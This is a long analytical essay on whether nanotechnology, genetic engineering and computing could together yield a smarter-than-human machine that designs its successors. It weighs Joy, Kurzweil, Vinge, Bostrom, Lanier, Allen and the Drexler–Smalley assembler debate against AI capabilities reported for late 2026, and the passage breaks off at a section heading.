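# Whether nanotechnology, genetic engineering and computing can together produce a smarter-than-human machine that designs its successors

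## The argument and where it came from

Around the year 2000, several technologists argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and computing would soon combine to produce an artificial mind with human-level intellect, running at the speed of electronics and able to design better versions of itself. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) presented this as a warning in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) welcomed a similar prospect in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had already called the expected event the Singularity in *Technological Singularity*. He meant the point at which minds greater than human ones drive technical progress and older models of the future stop working.

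### The three technologies

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a strand of DNA is about two nanometres wide. At this scale a material can be stronger, conduct electricity better or react more readily than the same substance in bulk. The technologists of 2000 had more ambitious goals, including molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as the components of a circuit, and the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that builds objects, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Progress with new materials, or even with very small transistors, does not by itself bring an assembler any closer.

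Genetic engineering alters an organism's DNA in the laboratory. A biologist may change a single base pair (one "letter" of the code), delete a stretch of DNA or add a new one, sometimes from another species. *Genetic Engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, includes cancer therapies, brewing yeasts and modified crops and livestock among its examples. Of the three technologies as people imagined them in 2000, genetic engineering was the furthest along in practice. Joy noted that US regulators had already approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release, and that more than half of the world's soybeans carried genes from other forms of life.

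Computing covers both hardware and software. The forecasts relied on Moore's law, chip pioneer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size doubles about every two years. Joy called the third technology "robotics" and abbreviated the set to GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. "Robotics" is a little misleading, since the robot's body hardly matters to the argument. Kurzweil, who used the same trio in *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), wrote that he meant artificial intelligence in all its forms, and only incidentally machines shaped like people.

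### Vinge's four routes

Vinge presented his paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own. A large computer network and its users might do so together. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Or people might use biology to improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend on better computer hardware. Because hardware had been improving steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

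The number of routes to superhuman intelligence gave Vinge confidence, because any one of them would be enough. A writer who starts from his list but claims that the technologies must combine makes the forecast less likely to come true. If three developments each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent, while the chance that all three succeed is 12.5 per cent. Vinge's routes are less independent than that, since most of them need the same hardware.

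Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would make technical progress accelerate. It would speed up the creation of even more intelligent entities, which would then produce their own successors in even less time. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

### Kurzweil's overlapping revolutions

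Kurzweil gave a reason to expect the hardware trend that Vinge had extrapolated to last. He argued that each method of building computers follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow, then fast, then levels off, and another method takes over. He counted five methods so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When he plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century, he found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years from then to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace the flat chip, perhaps using nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. This is one of the two places where nanotechnology enters his argument.

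He also gave a simple mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's stock of knowledge about building computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

The solution is exponential growth in W, and therefore in V. Kurzweil then let total spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt = bNV. Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula that he printed for this case simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which is slower than the "double exponential" he described. His equations do give the double exponential when solved.)

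To compare machines with brains, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His curve reached that level for $1,000 around 2023. He called this "necessary but not sufficient". Processors have no intelligence until something organises them, and he proposed two main ways to do this. One was to train large neural networks, partly on the world's written documents, and the other was to scan a human brain and copy its design.

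By 2006 he was describing all this as "three overlapping revolutions". In The Futurist he wrote that genetics would let people reprogram the body against disease and ageing, that nanotechnology would let them rebuild bodies, brains and the physical world molecule by molecule, and that artificial intelligence was the most powerful of the three. He also asked which would come first, full nanotechnology or "strong AI", his term for machine thinking that exceeds that of humans. Nanotechnology could lead to strong AI by supplying the hardware and by sending microscopic robots into the brain to scan it in detail, and strong AI could lead to nanotechnology by solving the remaining design problems. He expected each field to help the other, with nanotechnology arriving around 2025 and strong AI around 2029.

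Genetics is missing from that exchange. Kurzweil gave it a large role in medicine but almost none in building the machine. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that biology, however much people improve it, will never match what they could engineer from scratch.

### Joy's essay

Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, a principal developer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and a designer of microprocessors. He met Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998, read part of Kurzweil's next book in preprint, and was alarmed. His essay is mostly about danger, but it also contains a four-step technical argument.

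The argument starts with Moore's law. Until 1999, Joy expected chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he concluded that chips could keep improving at the same rate for another 30 years.

Joy wrote that by 2030 industry would probably be able to build, in large quantities, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A millionfold gain is 20 doublings, or one every 18 months for 30 years. Joy relied on Kurzweil and Moravec for the comparison with a human brain, and the numbers roughly fit. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. A million times that is an eighth of his figure for a human brain, or three doublings short.

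Combining this computing power with new physical control over matter and a new understanding of genetics would let people "completely redesign the world". Replication and evolution, until then confined to nature, would become part of engineering.

Finally, Joy judged that advances in computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that from there it was "only a small step" to a robot that can make "evolved copies of itself".

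One weakness in this argument is that genetic engineering contributes nothing to the robot in the last step. The robot follows from computing power alone, and nanotechnology contributes by supplying the circuits. Joy feared a separate catastrophe from genetic engineering, an engineered plague like one he remembered from a Frank Herbert novel. His essay groups the three technologies chiefly because they share a danger. He observed that a bomb goes off once, but a robot, an engineered organism or an assembler could make more of itself. He wrote that this power of destructive self-replication should worry people "most of all", and it led him to call for researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

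Replicating is different from redesigning. A bacterium copies itself without understanding how it works, and the copy is no cleverer than the original. One of Joy's examples is even simpler, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids, here 32) that speeds up the production of more of itself. Natural selection among imperfect copies does produce new designs, but blindly and over many generations. A machine that designs its successor has to understand enough of its own construction to find a change that makes the next machine more capable. The phrase "evolved copies" conflates these processes, which is partly why the "small step" looks small.

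Joy's essay quickly drew doubts. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, a news report from March 2000, praised the essay but expressed "considerable cynicism" about a robotic world. It described self-replicating peptides as a very long way from self-replicating machines, pointed to the "relative failure" of artificial intelligence up to then, and asked whether someone might one day prove that no machine can exceed its inventor's intelligence.

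### The official version

The hopeful reading soon had government backing. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both of the US National Science Foundation, edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report that the foundation sponsored with the Department of Commerce. It grouped nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science under the initials NBIC. The contributors mainly wanted to make people healthier and more capable, not to build a machine that would replace them.

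A sceptical review, The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence*, highlighted the report's view that the obstacles were scientists' narrow specialisation and lack of cooperation. One contributor, James Canton, wrote of a "tyranny of reductionism" that was giving way to a more holistic science. On this view, the gains come from combining the fields, which is largely a matter of organisation. The report also counts cognitive science as one of its four fields, whereas Joy did not list knowledge of how minds work separately and let computing power stand in for it.

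### Five premises and a joint claim

Leave aside the forecasts about medicine and long life, and the argument for the machine needs five things to be true.

The hardware premise is that cheap computing power equal to a human brain's will be available. It fails if computing stops getting cheaper before then, and it is weakened if brains do much more computing than estimated. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought machines were ten to forty years from matching the brain, while a minority suspected that single neurons compute so much that the machines of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. Kurzweil held that even large errors in the estimate move the date by only a few years. Making up a factor of ten billion would take about 33 doublings, or 33 years at his rate of one a year, and less if the rate itself rises. His defence works only while the doubling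 continues, so a plateau in price would damage the premise more than a bad estimate of the brain's computing power.

The argument also depends on the mind premise, which is that some source, whether biology, a copied brain or machine learning, will supply the organisation needed to turn computing power into an intellect. Joy said little about this, which is odd, because he also wrote that in all his years of designing software and chips he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. It would count against the premise if brain-scale hardware existed for decades without any human-level intellect running on it, but not if the gap were only a few years, since Vinge, for one, expected the software to take many false starts and to arrive well after the hardware.

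The speed premise is that an intellect running on electronic hardware will think much faster than a brain. Kurzweil based it on the claim that electronic circuits are some ten million times faster than the connections between neurons, which each perform about 200 calculations per second. But a machine with fast parts may need so many steps for each thought that it thinks no faster than a person. Vinge himself mentioned the possibility of a human equivalent on weak hardware that would be "literally slow". One can test the premise by comparing how long machines and people take to do the same whole task. It is false if machines of human ability take about as long as people.

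The successor premise is that a smarter-than-human machine can design a machine better than itself. The impossibility proof that The Register imagined would refute it. Even without a proof, the premise would be in doubt if a machine did ordinary professional work as well as people do but could not improve its own design without them. Similarly, Vinge expected that if engineers could not automate hardware design, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful computers but no runaway self-improvement.

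A runaway requires more than one better successor, so the argument also relies on the compounding premise, that each generation makes the next improvement larger or quicker. Kurzweil's model includes this premise because a unit of computing power (V) adds the same amount of knowledge (W) however much people already know. If new knowledge instead gets harder to find in proportion to the stock, then dW/dt = bV/W. Since V = aW, the right-hand side is the constant ab, and with spending held steady, knowledge grows linearly instead of exponentially. Gains that shrink from one generation to the next, for the same effort, would therefore be evidence against the premise.

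The joint claim, that the three technologies combined will produce the machine, is separate from all five. It has a strong form, in which all three are needed, and a weak form, in which each speeds up the others. Neither Joy nor Kurzweil really commits to the strong form, though talk of combination suggests it. Joy's robot does not need genetics. Kurzweil came closer in 2001, when he attributed the Singularity to the "interplay and myriad synergies" of many revolutions and not to computation alone. But in The Futurist he defended the weak form. He took seriously the possibility that strong AI comes first and then solves the problems of nanotechnology, which it could hardly do if it needed full nanotechnology to exist.

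A single smarter-than-human machine that can design its successors, built without one of the three technologies, would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to test, because almost any two sciences help each other a little. Evidence against it would have to show that progress in one field depended hardly at all on the other two. Both forms of the joint claim could fail while all five premises held. The machine would then still be built, but by a shorter route than the people who predicted it described.

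## What smarter than human means, and whether a machine can be

A machine could be smarter than a person in more than one way, and the argument for a machine that designs its successors does not need all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster at other work. *Superintelligence 5* compares these to the ways one baker can be better than another, by working faster, making more cakes or making nicer ones.

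### Better, faster or more

Vinge had drawn part of this distinction in 1993. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and kept "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

At a millionfold speed-up, the thousand years would take under nine hours, and the dog would presumably learn a lot about smells but no algebra. Adding more dogs does not help either. A million dogs could search a forest faster than one, but nobody can divide algebra into steps simple enough for a dog. Greater speed and numbers let minds do more of what they can already do, but they don't help with a task if those minds can't do any part of it.

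The example is less decisive about people. Unlike a dog, a person can write things down, check them later and hand them on, so a person with a thousand years, a library and enough notebooks could make a lot of progress. A person with unlimited time could also use pencil and paper to carry out the steps of any computer program, including one far more intelligent than they are. In practice, producing even one sentence of the program's output would take longer than a lifetime, and the person would first have to know which program to run. Still, people seem to be above a threshold where extra time brings new kinds of ability. Bostrom made a related argument that the three forms differ in the tasks they can do directly but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. A fast mind of ordinary human quality, for example, could spend centuries of its own time on research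 into better minds.

The 2000 argument starts from human-level intellect at machine speed, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. If human engineers can build a better AI system, a machine that matches them can too, and sooner. Strong superhumanity would come later, as a result of machines building better machines.

Adding more minds has its own limits. The reading guide estimates that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people would be only a little faster than one. More minds help when a task splits into parts, but they spend some of their effort communicating. *Superintelligence*, Pollock's page of reading notes on Bostrom's book of the same name, quotes Bostrom on problems that a loose group of minds would fail to solve. These problems have many interdependent parts and no step that can be verified separately.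 Bostrom suggests that some scientific breakthroughs, and perhaps much of philosophy, are like this.

Software has an advantage over people because, once one good mind exists as a program, its owner can copy it as often as the hardware allows. Bostrom pointed out that a group of near-identical programs with a common goal would also avoid much of the quarrelling that slows human organisations.

Bostrom called people "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He meant that they filled that niche because they got there first, and that there is no reason to think theirs is the best mind biology could produce. This is a good argument that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show by how much.

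### Drexler's estimate

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the assembler famous, estimated how much faster than a brain a machine could work. A nerve impulse travels at no more than about 120 metres a second, and an electronic signal goes about a million times faster. Drexler reasoned that a device with the layout of a brain but with electronic parts should therefore do what a brain does about a million times faster. It would also use energy a million times faster, drawing 15 megawatts where a living brain uses roughly 15 watts. He would cool the device with three tons of water a minute, and he expected it to do an engineer's year of work in ten seconds.

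The arithmetic holds up. A year of eight-hour days, with no weekends off, is 365 × 8 × 3,600 seconds, or about 10.5 million, and a millionth of that is 10.5 seconds. Three metric tons a minute is 50 kilograms a second. Each kilogram of water absorbs 4,186 joules for every degree it warms, so the rise in temperature is

15,000,000 / (50 × 4,186) ≈ 72 °C.

Water that went in at 20 °C would come out at 92 °C, just below boiling, or at about 99 °C if the tons are American short tons. The device uses the same energy as the brain for a year's work, about 44 kilowatt-hours, because it draws a million times the power for a millionth of the time.

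So heat is not a fatal problem. But Drexler assumed a device with one working part for each working part of the brain, all running at once. Building it would require both assemblers and detailed knowledge of the brain's layout. Engineers also spend part of their year waiting for parts and tests rather than thinking.

Current AI models work differently, and they are nowhere near a million times faster than people. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips fetch billions of stored numbers from memory and do arithmetic with them, and they normally finish one token before starting the next. In a brain, every connection is a separate physical object, and all of them can be active at once. A chip has far fewer circuits, so each must do many pieces of the work in turn, which uses up much of the chip's advantage in raw speed. A model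 that writes 100 words a second is about 40 times as fast as a person speaking at 150 words a minute, while Drexler's device, at a million times the person's speed, would produce 2.5 million words a second.

The gap is also visible in long tasks. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of its Claude models, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. This took the model 60 hours. At Drexler's rate, 60 hours would equal about 20,000 years of an engineer's work, and the attack, though impressive, did not require that much. The speed premise seems to hold for a lot of the written work today's models do, but by a factor closer to tens than to a million. Their owners make up some of the difference by running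 many copies at once.

### Objections in principle

All this assumes that a machine can have a human-level intellect. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological hardware, but the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", so doubters had little reason to attend. Vinge named Penrose's and Searle's arguments as the most respected on the other side.

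The philosopher John Searle was in the hotel bar when Joy met Kurzweil in 1998. As Joy remembered it, Kurzweil was predicting that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle countered that this couldn't happen because the robots couldn't be conscious. Searle's best-known argument is the Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what this man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

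A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and notes, not to the man alone. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and still not understand the language. Philosophers still disagree about who is right. The dispute makes little difference to whether a machine could design its successors, because Searle grants that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If a room of this kind produced chip designs, the chips would work. The runaway could therefore happen without any understanding, even if Searle is right. Vinge wrote that there may never be a Singularity if Searle's critique is valid, but that doesn't follow.

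The argument from Gödel's theorem is more threatening, since it is about what a machine can do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas put it forward in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel had proved that if a set of axioms F is consistent, is rich enough for arithmetic and has theorems that a machine could list, then there is a sentence G that cannot be proved from F. G amounts to the statement that G has no proof in F, so if F is consistent, G is true. Suppose that a machine can produce all the mathematics a person can, and that its output corresponds to some F. The person can see that the corresponding G is true, but the machine can never prove it, so the person is not that machine. Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

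The weak step is the claim that the person can see that G is true. The person can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and the theorem puts no such limit on a machine that sometimes makes them too, as Alan Turing noted more than a decade before Lucas wrote. Penrose later proposed that brains use some physical process that no computer can simulate, but few logicians or neuroscientists support this idea. Even if the argument worked, it would only stop each machine from proving certain peculiar sentences. The machine might still be better than every human at the rest of mathematics, and at engineering.

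### Fragile software

People who wrote software for a living had a more practical objection. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, responded to Joy and Kurzweil within the year in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He pointed out that if computers are to design their own successors, someone has to write the software that starts the process, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could write it.

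Lanier thought that faster hardware would not help much, because software was getting worse as chips got better. Ten years earlier, he wrote, a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. By 2000 he had a laptop that was better in every respect, but the indexing ran overnight. One cause was that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. If the work grows as the square of the size, Joy's millionfold faster machine can handle a problem only a thousand times bigger. Another cause was that parts of a computer improve at different rates, so disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that read the disks. The worst problem was what Lanier called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", and large programs accumulate old code that does not quite fit with the new.

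Joy partly agreed. He had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, and described the software and hardware he worked on as fragile. He wrote that in his experience "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He took this as a reason to expect the future to go badly, though it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the intelligent robot would arrive by 2030.

Kurzweil replied to the mathematical point in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He noted that the brain works in real time despite its slow connections, so some method must exist that avoids excessive overhead. He expected researchers to find it by copying the brain's massively parallel design. The brain's example is a strong answer because it shows that the obstacle is not a law of nature. But Kurzweil's route to the method depends on copying the brain, which Lanier had no particular reason to think was close.

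Lanier also considered whether the program might develop by itself, without anyone writing it. He said that more than a decade of work on evolving software by something like natural selection had produced some fascinating isolated results but nothing that improved software in general. He imagined a neural network that grows with Moore's law until it has an insight and rewrites its own operating system. He objected that, in every known example, the layer of a system that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

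### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves renewed the criticism in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that the hardware might arrive but argued that the software would not, at least by Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their case into steps. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain would require brain science to speed up enormously, but it advances irregularly and shows no sign of exponential growth. Duplicating a brain requires much of the same knowledge, since a scan is of little use to someone who does not know how the parts behave. AI research, the route that builds from scratch, seemed to Allen and Greaves to be far from the goal and not speeding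 up.

They called the underlying difficulty the complexity brake. In the extract that Kling reproduced in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. They thought the brain was an extreme case because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

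Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he was parodying. He also argued that the genome contains the design of the brain, and that without its repetitions it comes to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concern the brain. That is less than many commercial programs. He concluded that the brain's structures cannot all be designed separately, and that most of them must be copies of a few patterns. He acknowledged that learning and experience add a great deal of information, but said that the same is true of AI systems.

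Neither side proved its point. AI Impacts observed that Allen's claims about slow progress were too qualitative to show whether the goal was out of reach by a given date. Kurzweil's byte count limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but short instructions can still be very hard to work out. His remark about learning turned out to be the important one, because if a brain is a fairly compact design plus a lifetime of data, an engineer might succeed with a different compact design and different data, without understanding the brain at all.

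### Abilities that nobody wrote

A modern language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The training program gives the network a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered it, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, and eventually some of the reasoning that the text records. In a later stage, the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones.

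The code for all this is short compared with what the finished model can do. Nobody writes the rules for translating Portuguese or finding a bug. Lanier was right that people could not write an intelligent program by hand, but training a network does not require them to. His complaint that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics" does not apply to a trained network, because the network is a statistical object. A typing error that would crash an ordinary program usually makes no difference to it. More hardware did not help Lanier's indexing program, but it does help networks, because larger networks trained on more data make fewer errors. Researchers can forecast the improvement reasonably well, although each equal step takes several times as much computing power as the last.

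Allen and Greaves had dismissed building machine intelligence from scratch because it looked slow in 2011. Their complexity brake is a claim about understanding, and training avoids it by producing abilities that the engineers do not understand. Lanier had already complained in 2000 that AI was turning into a craft whose practitioners no longer cared how what they built worked. A drawback is that when a trained model goes wrong, its makers often can't find and fix the faulty part, as they could in a conventional program. The model may give a fluent, confident and false answer, which in some ways is worse than a crash.

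### What models can do in late 2026

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Lanier warned that the machine can win because the judge has become stupider. People were already borrowing money they did not need, he wrote, in order to look good to the crude programs that set their credit ratings. The most useful evidence of a machine's intelligence is therefore work whose quality does not depend on anyone's impression of the machine.

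Mathematics provides the best evidence of what machines can do, since a computer can check a proof line by line. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The next month Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reported that a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, but accepted that AI can now solve major ones.

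A sceptic might attribute this to the vast mathematical literature in the training data, which should help less on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Part of the result is therefore due to the software around the model, but the rise in eight months is very large on either setup.

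In software, models often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their work is not always good enough to keep. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades a model's changes to a program on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) compared models on this test, and the best scored 49.1 per cent. Physical tasks are harder still for general-purpose models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best succeeded in 61 attempts out of 100.

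Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), described a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with verifiable answers and performance on open-ended ones. The training method probably explains much of this gap, because an automatic check can reward a correct proof much more easily than a wise choice of problem. Bostrom described similar problems, which have no separate steps to verify and which large groups of loosely connected minds fail to solve. Running a million copies of a model should therefore help least on open-ended tasks, where the model is already weakest. Designing a better AI system involves both kinds of work, because a test can score a finished design but nothing comparable can score the decision about which design to try.

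## Nanotechnology as a source of computing power

Training neural networks avoids Lanier's objections, but it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so it still depends on the hardware premise. Joy and Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to keep making computing power cheaper once flat silicon chips reached their limits. That computing power is now largely available, but whether nanotechnology provided it depends on how the word is defined.

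### Assemblers and chip factories

In the mid-1980s Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean what assemblers would make possible. Other scientists then applied the word to almost any work with very small things, so he switched to "molecular manufacturing". He explained this in an open letter to the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley. The letter opens their exchange, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

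Chip factories work at the nanometre scale using a different method, lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, gases etch the material underneath, and later steps add metal or insulator. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build up the chip's layers. The most advanced machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which they make by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The finest wires on the resulting chips are a little over 20 nanometres apart, or close to a hundred silicon atoms. The "3-nanometre" in the name of a manufacturing process is a brand and doesn't match any dimension of the chip. Lithography easily meets the official definition of nanotechnology, but it doesn't place atoms individually. Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* contrasts Drexler's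 goal with methods of this kind, which handle "atoms in unruly herds".

An assembler would place atoms deliberately. In Drexler's 1986 description, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a box supports a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a reader pulls in a tape, a long molecule with bumps along it, and turns the pattern of bumps into arm movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in small groups of atoms, and the arm presses each group against the unfinished object, where a chemical reaction bonds it. The whole device contains about a million atoms. Drexler thought it could place a million groups a second, because an arm fifty million times shorter than a person's can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often.

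A single assembler would still be too slow to make anything visible. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10^22 atoms, and placing them at a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years, so Drexler wanted assemblers to copy themselves. He allowed a billion atoms for a complete replicator, including extra arms and a simple computer, so each copy would take a thousand seconds to build. After ten hours of doubling, 68 billion replicators working together could place the gram of carbon in about eight and a half days.

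Drexler later replaced the free-floating replicators with a nanofactory, a desktop machine in which small devices join molecules into parts and larger devices join the parts. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, suggests a laptop with a billion processors as one product. Drexler had described a design for such a processor in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). It computes with sliding rods instead of electric currents, measures less than half a micrometre across, and should carry out a billion instructions a second on about 60 billionths of a watt. A billion of them would draw 60 watts and perform 10^18 instructions a second. The Foresight Institute expected computers like these to run AI systems that design further products for the nanofactory, so that nanotechnology and AI would speed each other up. This is the clearest version of the weak form of the joint claim.

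The difficulty is building the first nanofactory, because the tools needed to build it are themselves molecular machines. Drexler proposed a way to start in a 1981 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Cells already make molecular machines out of proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into definite shapes, and biologists can make a cell produce any chain by writing the matching DNA. But nobody could predict how a given chain would fold. Drexler pointed out that engineers have an easier task than biologists, who have to explain the proteins that evolution happened to produce. An engineer can pick, from a vast number of possible chains, one that folds predictably. Designed proteins would build the first crude positioning devices, which would build better devices out of tougher materials, and so on up to the nanofactory.

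### Smalley's objections

Smalley attacked the idea in Scientific American in September 2001. He pictured an assembler with tiny fingers that pick up atoms one at a time. When two atoms bond, the atoms around them also move, perhaps five to fifteen in a space a nanometre across. Smalley argued that an assembler would need a finger to control each one, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. They would also be sticky, because an atom reactive enough to bond to the object would bond to the finger, which could not then let go. A page from the Foresight Institute quotes his conclusion that Drexler's vision would require "magic fingers".

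Drexler answered that none of his designs had fingers of this kind. An assembler would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would do precise chemistry without fingers. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time and adds the matching amino acid to a growing chain.

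I think "fat fingers" fails as a general objection here, since every living cell contains programmable machines that build molecules exactly.

Stickiness is a constraint, but a weaker one than Smalley supposed. The tool has to hold its load less tightly than the object being built does, and chemists can sometimes arrange that.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it to argue against Drexler. If the assembler uses something like an enzyme, he asked, where does the enzyme come from, and how does the machine detect a damaged one? He added that enzymes need water, so they cannot make anything that water destroys. Living things build many kinds of structures, but none makes a silicon crystal, steel, copper or titanium, so an assembler that used enzymes could not build a computer chip. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that, in Smalley's words,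 "has eluded us for centuries". The Foresight Institute presented this reply as agreement that assemblers could use enzyme-like tools, which leaves out most of his argument.

Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Molecules in a test tube collide at random, so the chemist has to find ingredients that react only in the right place. In a nanofactory, machinery would bring the ingredients together and keep everything else apart, so a highly reactive molecule could react at one chosen spot. He expected a million such steps a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer. Enzymes and other molecules in solution would be used only to build the first machines.

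Smalley countered that although a robot arm can push two molecules together along a few directions, a reaction depends on how all the nearby atoms shift, and the arm would usually produce the wrong reaction. Drexler had said that in such cases the engineer should choose different conditions or a different product. Smalley doubted that more than a "very, very short list" of combinations would work.

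By this point they were disagreeing about how many useful reactions a positioning machine can carry out reliably, which they could not settle by letter. A 2004 commentary in The New Atlantis held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since he set out his ideas in detail. But nobody had built any part of a nanofactory. Congress had asked the US National Academies whether manufacturing by molecular self-assembly was feasible, and their report *A Matter of Size* (2006) took neither side. The committee found that one could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems in theory, but could not predict with confidence what anyone would achieve. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

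### Molecular machines since then

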